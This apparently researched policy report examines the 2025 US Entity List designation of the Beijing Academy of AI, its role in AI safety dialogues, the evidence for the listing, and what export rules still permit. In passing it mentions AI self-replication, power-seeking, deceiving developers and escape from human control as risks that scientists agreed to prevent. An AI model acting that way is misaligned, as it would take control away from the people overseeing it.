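# The US Entity List designation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its effect on AI safety cooperation

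## What is the Beijing Academy of AI, and why did it matter to safety cooperation?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), known in Chinese as Zhiyuan, is a non-profit research institute. It trains AI models, releases many of them for anyone to download, and runs one of China's main AI conferences every year. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send controlled goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on this list.

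Export controls ordinarily have little to do with talks between scientists, but this listing was relevant to them because BAAI also hosted such talks. In the two years before the listing, BAAI included AI safety research in its conference programme and co-hosted a Track 2 dialogue in Beijing. AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including harm that follows when people lose control of them. A Track 2 dialogue is a meeting of experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments (when officials join in, diplomats call it Track 1.5).

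### Founding, money and leadership

Beijing's municipal science and technology commission and Haidian District launched BAAI in November 2018, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. A contributor to ChinAI (2019), a newsletter on Chinese AI, wrote that BAAI's job was to carry out the Zhiyuan Action Plan, Beijing's own AI plan, and that the national science ministry supported it. The science minister and the mayor both attended the opening. Peking University, whose professor Huang Tiejun became the first dean, grouped BAAI with two other new Beijing institutes, one for brain research and one for quantum information, all working under the "direction and support" of the city and district governments.

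On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, BAAI calls itself a "private non-profit organization". After the listing it protested that it was "non-governmental", as Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*. Analysts abroad instead emphasize its government backing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, count BAAI among China's "government-backed research centers". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by Elmgren and Guest (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, names the Beijing government and the science ministry as BAAI's funders and groups it with institutes funded mainly or wholly by the state.

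These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A nonprofit institute can have companies and universities as founding members, as BAAI says it does, and still depend on the state. But describing BAAI only as "private" would mislead a newcomer. Public funding also doesn't settle the question the listing raised about military work.

Three men led BAAI in the years up to 2025. Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, was its founding chairman. Huang later moved from dean to chairman, and by June 2024 Wang Zhongyuan was running the institute. At a roundtable in March 2024, Zhang publicly raised the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction and called for at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending to go to safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* ranked the speech among his strongest statements on the subject.

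Most of BAAI's work, though, was ordinary AI development. In 2021 it released Wudao 1, which Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*, calls China's first large language model. Several of the researchers behind it went on to lead start-ups. BAAI's most widely used products are the BGE models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search by meaning. By 2024 Microsoft and Amazon were among the cloud companies offering them, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). BAAI also wrote software for training and running models on eight different kinds of chip, but it still used American hardware. It and China Telecom built one family of language models on 112 servers of A800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

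Jiang gave a total of more than 47 million downloads for BAAI's open models in June 2024. By March 2025, according to Chen, the academy was claiming nearly 600 million for about 200 models. A change in what BAAI counted could explain part of this twelvefold rise in nine months. Jiang's comparison with Meta's Llama 3, which had 1.2 million downloads, sets the academy's whole catalogue against a single series that was two months old. The figures do show that developers well beyond China had downloaded BAAI's models before the US government acted.

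### The conference up to 2024

BAAI held its first conference in 2019. According to ChinAI, 1,500 people attended, including more than 100 experts from seven countries, among them the United States and Britain. The 2022 conference was held online with more than 200 experts from China and abroad, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022). Elmgren and Guest call the event arguably China's most prestigious AI conference, and *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives its nickname as the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show that much of China watches at the lunar new year.

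Safety became a prominent part of the conference programme in June 2023, with a full day on "AI Safety and Alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend). Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, co-hosted and moderated the day. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking universities and BAAI itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the day by video and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment work. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, discussed how countries might cooperate before an arms race began. Huang argued that people know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun,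 and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), Hinton, who had just left Google, said in the conference's closing talk that he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

Deputy science minister Wu Zhaohui and a deputy mayor also spoke at the opening of BAAI's event. Five months later, Wu represented China at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park.

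The June 2024 conference again drew more than 200 scholars and industry leaders, with speakers from OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley, and again had a safety forum. Speakers at the two years' forums included Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Elmgren and Guest point out that the forums covered subjects specific to the most advanced systems, such as scalable oversight and responsible scaling policies. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge an AI system's work when it is too complex to check unaided. A responsible scaling policy commits a developer to testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards as those abilities appear.

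In 2024 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, sat on a safety panel with Chinese and Western participants. Britain and the United States had by then set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, but China had not. In reply to Tegmark, several of the Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues treat this as the first sign that China might create one. It did so in February 2025 in the form of a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), with BAAI as a member. Support for the idea probably predated the panel, since the Communist Party's leadership put AI safety supervision among its goals for the next five years only a month after the panel, and Singer and colleagues trace the network to years of work by a group centred on Tsinghua.

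Much of the foreign presence at these conferences was remote even in good years. The 2022 conference was entirely online and the 2023 one was mixed, so a foreign scientist appearing by video in 2025 or 2026 is not in itself a sign of damage. Many researchers who wrote well-known papers on language models did travel to Beijing in 2023 to present them. The published totals combine Chinese and foreign experts, so the baseline for foreign participation before the listing is mostly a set of names and employers. It is strongest for the leading American laboratories, whose staff appeared in both 2023 and 2024.

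### The Beijing dialogue of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that end in joint statements on extreme risks. The first took place near Oxford in October 2023, and the second in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, organised the Beijing meeting with BAAI as its Chinese partner.

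Hinton, Yao and Yoshua Bengio, all Turing Award winners, took part. So did Zhang and Huang from BAAI, and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto. On the first day, the scientists discussed research and possible regulation, and agreed on a text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

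The joint statement listed five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. It called on governments to enforce these red lines by registering large training runs. It also called for better tests, closer technical cooperation, and more than a third of AI research funding to go to safety.

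Concordia AI counted 24 signatories, including BAAI's leaders, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and British government officials. Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, a research head at ByteDance, were unexpected signatories because they had not previously shown much public concern about such risks. Concordia AI also noted that the text did not bind either company to do anything. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on safety. Some agreement was likely, since the attendees were already willing to discuss extinction.

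BAAI is named as co-host of the meeting, and its leaders' signatures are on record. FAR.AI calls the event a partnership but doesn't say who paid for it or who brought the officials into the room. BAAI may have brought them, since it had the backing of the city and the science ministry and China's premier visited it that same month, but this is an inference. People from BAAI signed all three statements that IDAIS had issued by the end of 2024, including the third, from Venice, where the Safe AI Forum worked with a different partner, the Berggruen Institute. The series was already changing hosts from one meeting to the next before the United States listed BAAI.

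### Its own safety research

In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest surveyed the Chinese bodies that foreign AI safety institutes might want to talk to. They judged that BAAI's biggest contribution to safety was probably its promotion of international cooperation, and they recommended it as a counterpart for that purpose alone. They suggested the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, for model testing.

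The technical record supports them. BAAI's main testing platform, FlagEval, mostly measures how capable a model is. Its "safety and values" category tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks or crime or leaks private data, but also whether it harms the "national image" or slanders the Communist Party. FlagEval had no test of whether a model could act harmfully on its own or escape human control, which Britain's institute was developing tests for. The Shanghai laboratory, by contrast, had published a benchmark that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons as well as manipulation. Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper that explained in detail how a very capable system might escape human control. It was one of the fullest treatments of the subject in Chinese, but he did not list his BAAI affiliation on it.

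BAAI did more on shared rules and standards. It coordinated the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which called for continued research on the risks of superintelligence. Its vice president Lin Yonghua chaired an international working group on a standard for evaluating large language models. The academy also gave test data and models to a foundation linked to Singapore's government. This work is useful, but little of it directly concerns catastrophic risk.

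In their survey, Elmgren and Guest warned that Peng Cheng Lab, a state-funded institute in Shenzhen, was a less suitable partner because of its close links to the Chinese armed forces. They gave no such warning in their entry on BAAI. This shows that careful outsiders regarded BAAI as an acceptable partner five months before the listing, though it does not prove that BAAI had no defence work, since Elmgren and Guest worked from open sources.

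### Who else could host

Tsinghua University was the most obvious alternative and in some respects was ahead of BAAI. Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Zhang Ya-Qin had started IDAIS with Bengio and Russell, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The university's Center for International Security and Strategy ran a Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington. Its Institute for AI International Governance, under Xue Lan, organised a yearly international forum, which universities in Singapore and Hong Kong co-hosted in Singapore in December 2024. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research hosted Tegmark and the safety researcher David Krueger on 8 June 2023, the day before that year's BAAI Conference opened, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact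 and Risks* (2023).

Shanghai had the World AI Conference, held every July. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024, showing higher-level political backing than BAAI's event, which a deputy minister had opened the year before. Concordia AI ran its own frontier safety forum there, whose participants included Zhang Ya-Qin and Bengio (Concordia AI, 2024). The people who had organized BAAI's 2023 safety day could evidently do the same in another city. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was another possible alternative to BAAI and had stronger safety research, but Elmgren and Guest found only limited examples of its international work by late 2024.

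BAAI was replaceable as a venue, and some of the activity was moving to Shanghai before March 2025, but its mix of guests would be harder to reproduce. At the 2024 conference, the chief executives of Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest, four of China's leading model start-ups, shared a stage with BAAI's head. The event also had a safety forum and speakers from OpenAI and DeepMind. Tsinghua's forums drew mainly scholars, policy experts and former officials. If safety cooperation depends on reaching the engineers and executives who build the models, losing BAAI as a meeting place would do more harm than the number of alternative hosts suggests.

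## What did the US government decide in March 2025, and how strong is the public evidence?

On 25 March 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added about 80 organisations to the Entity List, more than 50 of them based in China. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covered 12 of them, including BAAI, and a companion rule covered the rest. The rule listing BAAI took effect that day and was published on 28 March in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette.

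Most of the other listings concerned military hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was targeting hypersonic weapons, ballistic missiles, nuclear programmes, Iranian drones and a South African flying school that it linked to the training of Chinese forces. The BIS press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), has AI in its headline, but of the five aims it sets out, only limiting China's high-performance computing and quantum technology for military use comes close to BAAI's work. Neither document mentions BAAI's conference or its safety dialogues. Officials may have discussed these in private, but there is no public sign that they did.

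### The stated grounds

BIS explained the listing of BAAI in one short paragraph, which also covers the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It accused both of "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" in support of China's military modernisation. It said specifically that they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". BIS identified no item, supplier, model, chip, contract or military customer.

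The charge about acquiring American items is a stock phrase. BIS used almost the same words that day about 27 Chinese entities with ties to hypersonic weapons and similar work. It used them again in September 2025 about the chip company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks. BAAI certainly had American items, since it trained models on Nvidia chips. The important question is whether it acquired them for the armed forces.

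The case therefore depends on the phrase "for defense purposes", which is ambiguous. Read narrowly, it means that BAAI built models for a military customer or with a military use in mind. In the press release, BIS described all 12 entities more loosely, as developing AI, supercomputers and chips for "end-users with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". A civilian project for a state-owned company with some defence business could fit that description.

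China Telecom, BAAI's partner on one family of language models, might qualify, because the Pentagon lists it as a "Chinese military company". The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives only one reason for the listing, which is that the Chinese state body that supervises central government companies owns and controls China Telecom. The joint model project is the closest public match to what BIS described, since it combines American chips, large models and a partner on a military list. But nothing shows that BIS relied on it, and China Telecom's state ownership is weak evidence of what the models were for.

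BIS gave somewhat fuller reasons for the other ten entities in the rule, mainly because it could connect them to companies it had already listed. The table compares the four sets of reasons, including those for the model developer Zhipu AI, which BIS had listed in January.

| Entities | What BIS alleged | Connected company named | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology (March 2025) | Acquiring US items for military modernisation; developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes | None | Presumption of denial |
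| Six Inspur subsidiaries (March 2025) | Helping Inspur to develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring US items | Inspur Group, listed in 2023 | Policy of denial |
| Henan Dingxin, Nettrix, Suma Technology and Suma-USI (March 2025) | Helping to develop China's fastest class of supercomputer; manufacturing for Sugon | Sugon, listed in 2019 | Policy of denial |
| Ten Zhipu companies (January 2025) | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | None | Presumption of denial |

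BIS named no connected company for the two AI developers and chose the slightly less strict licence policy for them. It did not explain this choice, but it might have had weaker evidence about them or wanted room to approve some exports.

### The legal test and the vote

To list an organisation, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. Officials don't have to prove the conduct as they would in a trial, and the activity doesn't have to be military or illegal.

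BIS asserted more about BAAI than the test required. It wrote that the two entities "have developed" models and chips for defence purposes, which is a claim about past conduct rather than a warning about risk. Legally, BIS needed only reasonable cause for this claim, though a reader could easily take it for an established finding.

The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, made the decision. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. BIS did not report how the members voted on BAAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any department objected.

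BIS listed BAAI without giving advance public notice or inviting comments, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. The exemption helps prevent organisations from stocking up on goods they are about to lose, but it also meant that nobody outside the government could challenge the evidence before the listing took effect. BIS published no evidence with the rule. It used the same exemption for Zhipu and was just as brief about its evidence. This silence is normal for the Entity List, so it doesn't show that the secret evidence on BAAI is weak.

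### The company down the hall

The joint paragraph makes it hard to know what BIS was accusing BAAI of. BIS may have meant that each entity developed both models and chips, or that BAAI developed only the models and the company developed the chips. The difference matters because BAAI is well known for models and for software that runs on many kinds of chip, but public descriptions of the academy don't usually mention chip design.

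The addresses suggest that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, also known as "Wisdom Technology", are connected. BIS located Wisdom Technology in suite B201C-1 on the third floor of Building 8, 1 Zhongguancun East Road, and one of BAAI's two addresses in the rule is suite B201D-1 on the same floor. The suite numbers are much better evidence than the street address, which covers a cluster of technology offices. Four of the listed Zhipu companies are in Building 9 at the same street number, according to the January rule.

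The neighbouring suites do not establish who owns the company, because a subsidiary, a spin-off or a start-up that BAAI was hosting could all plausibly have an office next door. BIS did not describe the relationship. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, which carried BAAI's protest, gives the company's name and BIS's accusation but nothing about the company's business. Chinese company registration records normally identify shareholders, so someone with access to them could probably find out who owns it.

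If BAAI controls the company, BAAI bears some responsibility for any defence chips the company made. If the company only rents space nearby, BIS may have put two separate cases into one paragraph, and the evidence about chips may have little to do with BAAI.

### What BIS had said about Zhipu

Ten weeks before it listed BAAI, BIS acted against Zhipu, whose head, Zhang Peng, had signed the statement on red lines at the Beijing dialogue of March 2024. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) of 16 January that ten Zhipu companies advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The Biden administration was then in its last week, and the BAAI listing came two months into Donald Trump's second term, so both administrations were concerned about Chinese AI developers.

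BIS made a more serious accusation against BAAI than against Zhipu, but offered the public no more support for it. It alleged that Zhipu's research helped the Chinese armed forces to modernise, which someone could accept simply by believing that any strong Chinese AI company benefits the military. It did not allege that Zhipu had bought American items or made anything for defence. It alleged that BAAI had done both, and general arguments about China's AI industry provide weaker support for a claim about purpose.

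BAAI's entry, unlike Zhipu's, also carries a footnote 4 designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology. BIS gave this designation to all 12 entities in the March rule, so it probably reflects the rule's focus on advanced computing more than anything officials knew about BAAI in particular.

### The replies from BAAI and the Chinese government

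BAAI protested within a day in a statement that ABC News quoted. It said it was "shocked", called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked the US government to withdraw it. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported the request in *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), published in the state-run China Daily, reported that BAAI also said its research results were public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. BAAI compared AI to electricity, calling it a resource for all of humanity.

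BAAI's openness only partly answers the accusation. Outsiders can inspect the models and datasets it has released but not its unreleased work, and an institute can publish most of its models while building others under contract. The press accounts quote BAAI's general denial, but they don't quote any specific statement that it has never worked for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or any explanation of the company down the hall.

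Listed Chinese organisations nearly always deny the charge. Zhipu had also said that its listing lacked a factual basis (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). Tencent called its inclusion on a Pentagon list "a mistake", the same word BAAI used in Chen's report. An institute with no defence work and one with a secret contract would probably issue much the same statement, so BAAI's denial is weak evidence either way.

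The Chinese government defended the listed organisations as a group. At a briefing on 26 March, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of abusing export controls to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises", violating international law and damaging supply chains. Guo did not mention BAAI's own record in the remarks that ABC News reported. When the Pentagon expanded one of its lists in June 2026, the ministry similarly accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the American law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

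### Looking for direct military work

Public evidence of military work by Chinese institutes exists because the PLA advertises many of its contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was asking for AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensor readings and combine data from many sources. A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. But close to three-quarters of the 338 winners that the study classified were newer vendors that reported no state ownership, so a civilian AI institute would not be unusual among them.

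The public evidence is detailed for some civilian institutions. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) reports that the Institute of Atmospheric Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had won 12 of 19 bids for military tenders, mainly to support the PLA's Strategic Support Force, and that it develops weather models for the military. Kharon found that at least five schools of Shanghai Jiao Tong University held licences for military-quality research and products, and that one of the university's laboratories had worked on parts for hypersonic anti-ship missiles. Kharon also linked Fudan University's chip research to Fudan Microelectronics, a partner whose customers include the PLA.

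The official notices and press coverage of BAAI's listing contain no comparable evidence, such as a PLA contract, a military production licence, a named defence customer or a paper written with a military university. No think tank or congressional committee appears to have published any either. Elmgren and Guest also raised no concern about military links in their 2024 entry on BAAI.

This absence makes it less likely that BAAI regularly competed for openly advertised PLA work. It is much weaker evidence against secret contracts, which the PLA would not advertise, or subcontracts, where only the main contractor's name might appear. Informal help between researchers would leave even fewer records.

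The public evidence could also miss any defence research that BAAI's part-time researchers did under other institutions' names. The Beijing Municipal Government once counted more than 260 people on BAAI's research team, of whom 94 were part-time "BAAI scholars". Many of these scholars presumably had their main jobs at universities and other institutes. The team behind the Wudao models included more than 100 researchers from Tsinghua, Peking and Renmin universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Tsinghua University. All four are civilian institutions, but CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published McFaul and colleagues' study, noted that affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the biggest winners of the PLA's AI contracts. These ties show how a link between BAAI and the military could have arisen, but they are not evidence that one did.

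### BAAI's absence from the Pentagon's lists

BAAI is on neither of the two Pentagon lists where one might expect to find an institute that works for the Chinese military.

One is the 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", named after a section of a 2021 defence law. The Pentagon updated it in June 2026, and it now has 188 names, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* (2026). The list includes Inspur and Sugon but not BAAI, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology or Zhipu.

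BAAI's absence from the Pentagon's list is only weak evidence in its favour, because the list covers only entities that do commercial business and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A non-profit institute in Beijing could work regularly for the PLA and still fall outside it. In the same update, the Pentagon removed ten entities because it had decided they did not operate in the United States, without clearing any of them of military ties.

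Inclusion would not have proved much either, because the definition extends to companies with an indirect affiliation to certain Chinese government bodies, as WilmerHale explained, and US courts generally defer to the Pentagon's judgement. The Pentagon says it listed the technology company Alibaba, for example, because of its affiliations with the industry ministry and the body that supervises state-owned companies. The Pentagon does at least publish a line or two of reasons for each entry and cite the part of the law that applies.

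The other list is more informative about BAAI because it covers foreign universities and research institutes, whether or not they operate in the United States. Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law requires the list, and the Pentagon uses it to protect research it funds. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows that the Pentagon added the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which belongs to the same group of city-backed institutes as BAAI, in June 2025, three months after BIS listed BAAI. BAAI was still not among the roughly 130 institutions in the latest version, published in July 2026 in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*.

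The Pentagon's July 2026 list includes Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which ran the Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution. The Pentagon therefore doesn't seem to exempt institutions for hosting dialogues.

The Defense Department has a seat on the committee that listed BAAI but has twice updated its own research list without adding it, which is odd. Different offices may maintain the two lists and work at different speeds. The evidence may also concern what BAAI bought, which matters more for export controls than for research funding. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce under secretary, told Kharon that when the government uses a power of this kind, it tends to start with easily defensible targets and add others later. BAAI could therefore still be added. For now, its absence is modest evidence against the idea that the whole US government sees BAAI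 as a military research institute.

BAAI was also on Taiwan's export-control list by February 2026, according to OpenSanctions, a database that combines many governments' lists. The Taiwanese entry repeats the US entry's aliases and addresses, down to the unusual order of "Building 8 No. 1, B201D-1". Taiwan most likely copied the US entry, in which case its listing adds no independent evidence.

### Open models and state money

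Even if the PLA uses BAAI's models, BAAI may not have made them for the PLA. BAAI releases its models openly, so military laboratories can download them as easily as civilian users can. Chinese military buyers have issued hundreds of tenders that involve models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models. Other private companies have won most of the work of building those models into military systems, which they can do without DeepSeek's involvement.

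China's military-civil fusion strategy encourages such borrowing by promoting the sharing of technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces. The government offers subsidies and tax breaks to companies that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. This makes military use of any good Chinese model more likely. But the strategy applies to every AI developer in the country, so it cannot explain why BIS chose BAAI, and it isn't evidence that BAAI developed its models for defence.

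"For defense purposes" would be a fair description of what US officials knew if BAAI's engineers had adapted a model for a PLA unit or trained one on military data, because that would be military work by BAAI. The phrase would be misleading if officials had only found BAAI's open models on military computers. That would also be military use of BAAI's models, but not military work by BAAI.

The academy clearly has ties to the government. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening of its annual conference ten weeks after the listing, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). An institute with such backing would find it hard to refuse a request from the armed forces, but these ties don't show that it ever received one. Many countries, including the United States, also commonly fund civilian AI research with public money.

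### What classified evidence could settle

The committee may have seen intelligence that outsiders have not, and on several questions a single good document would outweigh everything in the public record. Intercepted messages, purchase records or a copy of a contract could establish whether BAAI worked for a PLA unit, what it delivered and whether its leaders knew the purpose. They could also show who controls Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology and which of the two organizations made chips.

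Such a file could also be ambiguous. It might concern one part-time scholar, one purchase by the neighbouring company or one project with a state-owned partner, and officials would still have to decide whether that made BAAI a developer of AI for defence. The law requires only reasonable cause for that conclusion, and reasonable people could disagree about the same file. Proof of a defence contract also would not show that the people who organised BAAI's safety forums were involved in it.

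Most readers will never see the file, so they have to judge how far to trust the committee. The lack of any public contract and BAAI's absence from the Pentagon's research list count in its favour. The case against it rests on the committee's access to intelligence, the pressure that military-civil fusion puts on a state-backed institute, and BIS's decision to allege a defence purpose when the law would have let it allege less. This evidence makes some defence-related work by BAAI or its neighbour quite plausible, but the public record does not establish it.

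## What does the listing forbid, and what may researchers still do?

The Entity List restricts what people may send to BAAI. It doesn't forbid them to meet its researchers, write papers with them, use its models or accept its money. But the restriction covers unpublished software and technical know-how as well as chips, and a conversation can count as sending. For safety researchers, most of the legal difficulty concerns material they haven't published.

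The restriction comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. A researcher needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an "item subject to the EAR" if BAAI is a party to the transaction, and BIS will probably refuse to grant one.

### Which items the regulations cover

An item can be a physical good, a piece of software or "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, make, use or repair a product. Under section 734.3 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover all items in the United States and all items of American origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts or software exceed a certain share of the value, usually 25 per cent for goods going to China. Some foreign-made goods with no American parts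 are covered too, because they were made with the help of American technology or equipment.

Suppose BAAI gives an American team unpublished code, and the team fixes a mistake and emails the code back. Sending it back is an export because the code was in the United States, even though BAAI wrote it.

Information that doesn't fit the EAR's definition of technology falls outside the regulations. Scientists and former officials therefore don't need a licence to discuss red lines, treaty designs or how governments should respond to an accident. Most of the talk at a Track 2 dialogue is probably of this kind. Explaining unpublished engineering methods, such as how to train a model so that users can't easily remove its safeguards, may require a licence.

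### How a conversation becomes an export

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an email or a laptop in someone's luggage (section 734.13). A re-export goes from one foreign country to another. A transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, for example when a Chinese company passes an Nvidia server on to BAAI.

A conversation can also count as an export. Under section 734.15, a person "releases" technology by sharing it with a foreigner in speech or writing, or by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it. The regulations treat a release inside the United States as an export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American engineer in California who explains an unpublished technique to a visiting Chinese researcher from BAAI has therefore exported it to China and, most likely, to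 BAAI as well.

Passwords and software keys come under similar rules. If BIS lists an organisation after it has bought software, the supplier needs a licence to send it a renewal key. BAAI could therefore lose the use of American commercial software as its subscriptions run out.

### Why even ordinary items need a licence

Most everyday American products can go to most Chinese buyers without a licence. BIS labels items EAR99 if they are subject to the EAR but too ordinary to appear on its main control list. But BAAI's entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR". The law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies* that the ban on unlicensed exports to listed companies includes EAR99 items and binds foreigners as well as Americans.

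The listing also barred exporters from using most licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence. Goods already on their way to BAAI on 25 March 2025 could continue under the old terms until 24 April, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

An exporter can still apply for a licence to supply BAAI, but BIS reviews these applications under a presumption of denial, so it will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. This is less strict than the policy of denial that BIS applies to Inspur's subsidiaries. The difference probably matters little to a chip seller, but it could matter to a safety researcher, who might argue that helping BAAI test a model for dangerous abilities also protects Americans. BIS keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has made this argument.

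### Footnote 4 and foreign-made chips

A chip made in Taiwan or South Korea may contain nothing American, but the factory almost certainly uses some American equipment or design software. Footnote 4 covers such chips when two conditions hold (section 734.9(e)(2)):

- The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is such a product. Testing equipment counts.
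- The seller knows that BAAI is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into, or help to make, equipment that BAAI has made, bought or ordered.

The rule can cover an ordinary processor, not just an advanced AI chip. Read literally, it even covers a Chinese chip sold to BAAI in Beijing if the factory used American tools. But a Chinese seller with no American business has little reason to apply for a licence, and BIS would struggle to make it do so.

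BAAI would have had trouble buying the best AI chips even without the listing. Since 2023, a separate rule has required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains. But the listing has mattered more for chips since January 2026, when the US government eased its policy on some chip exports to China. The terms in the Federal Register exclude deals that the end-user controls prohibit. They also require Chinese buyers to screen out remote users subject to those controls, such as BAAI. Other Chinese institutes might benefit from the change, but BAAI probably can't, either as a buyer or as a customer of someone else's data centre.

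### Published work and fundamental research

The most important exclusion for researchers is for published material. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference generally open to the interested public is enough. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* points out that most open-source software is therefore outside the regulations. Some encryption software and certain files for making guns are exceptions.

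The exclusion depends on the material, not the recipient, so BAAI may download any published American program or paper, and an American may email BAAI a copy.

Section 734.8 adds a second exclusion for technology and software that arise from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* counts research intended for publication "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not".

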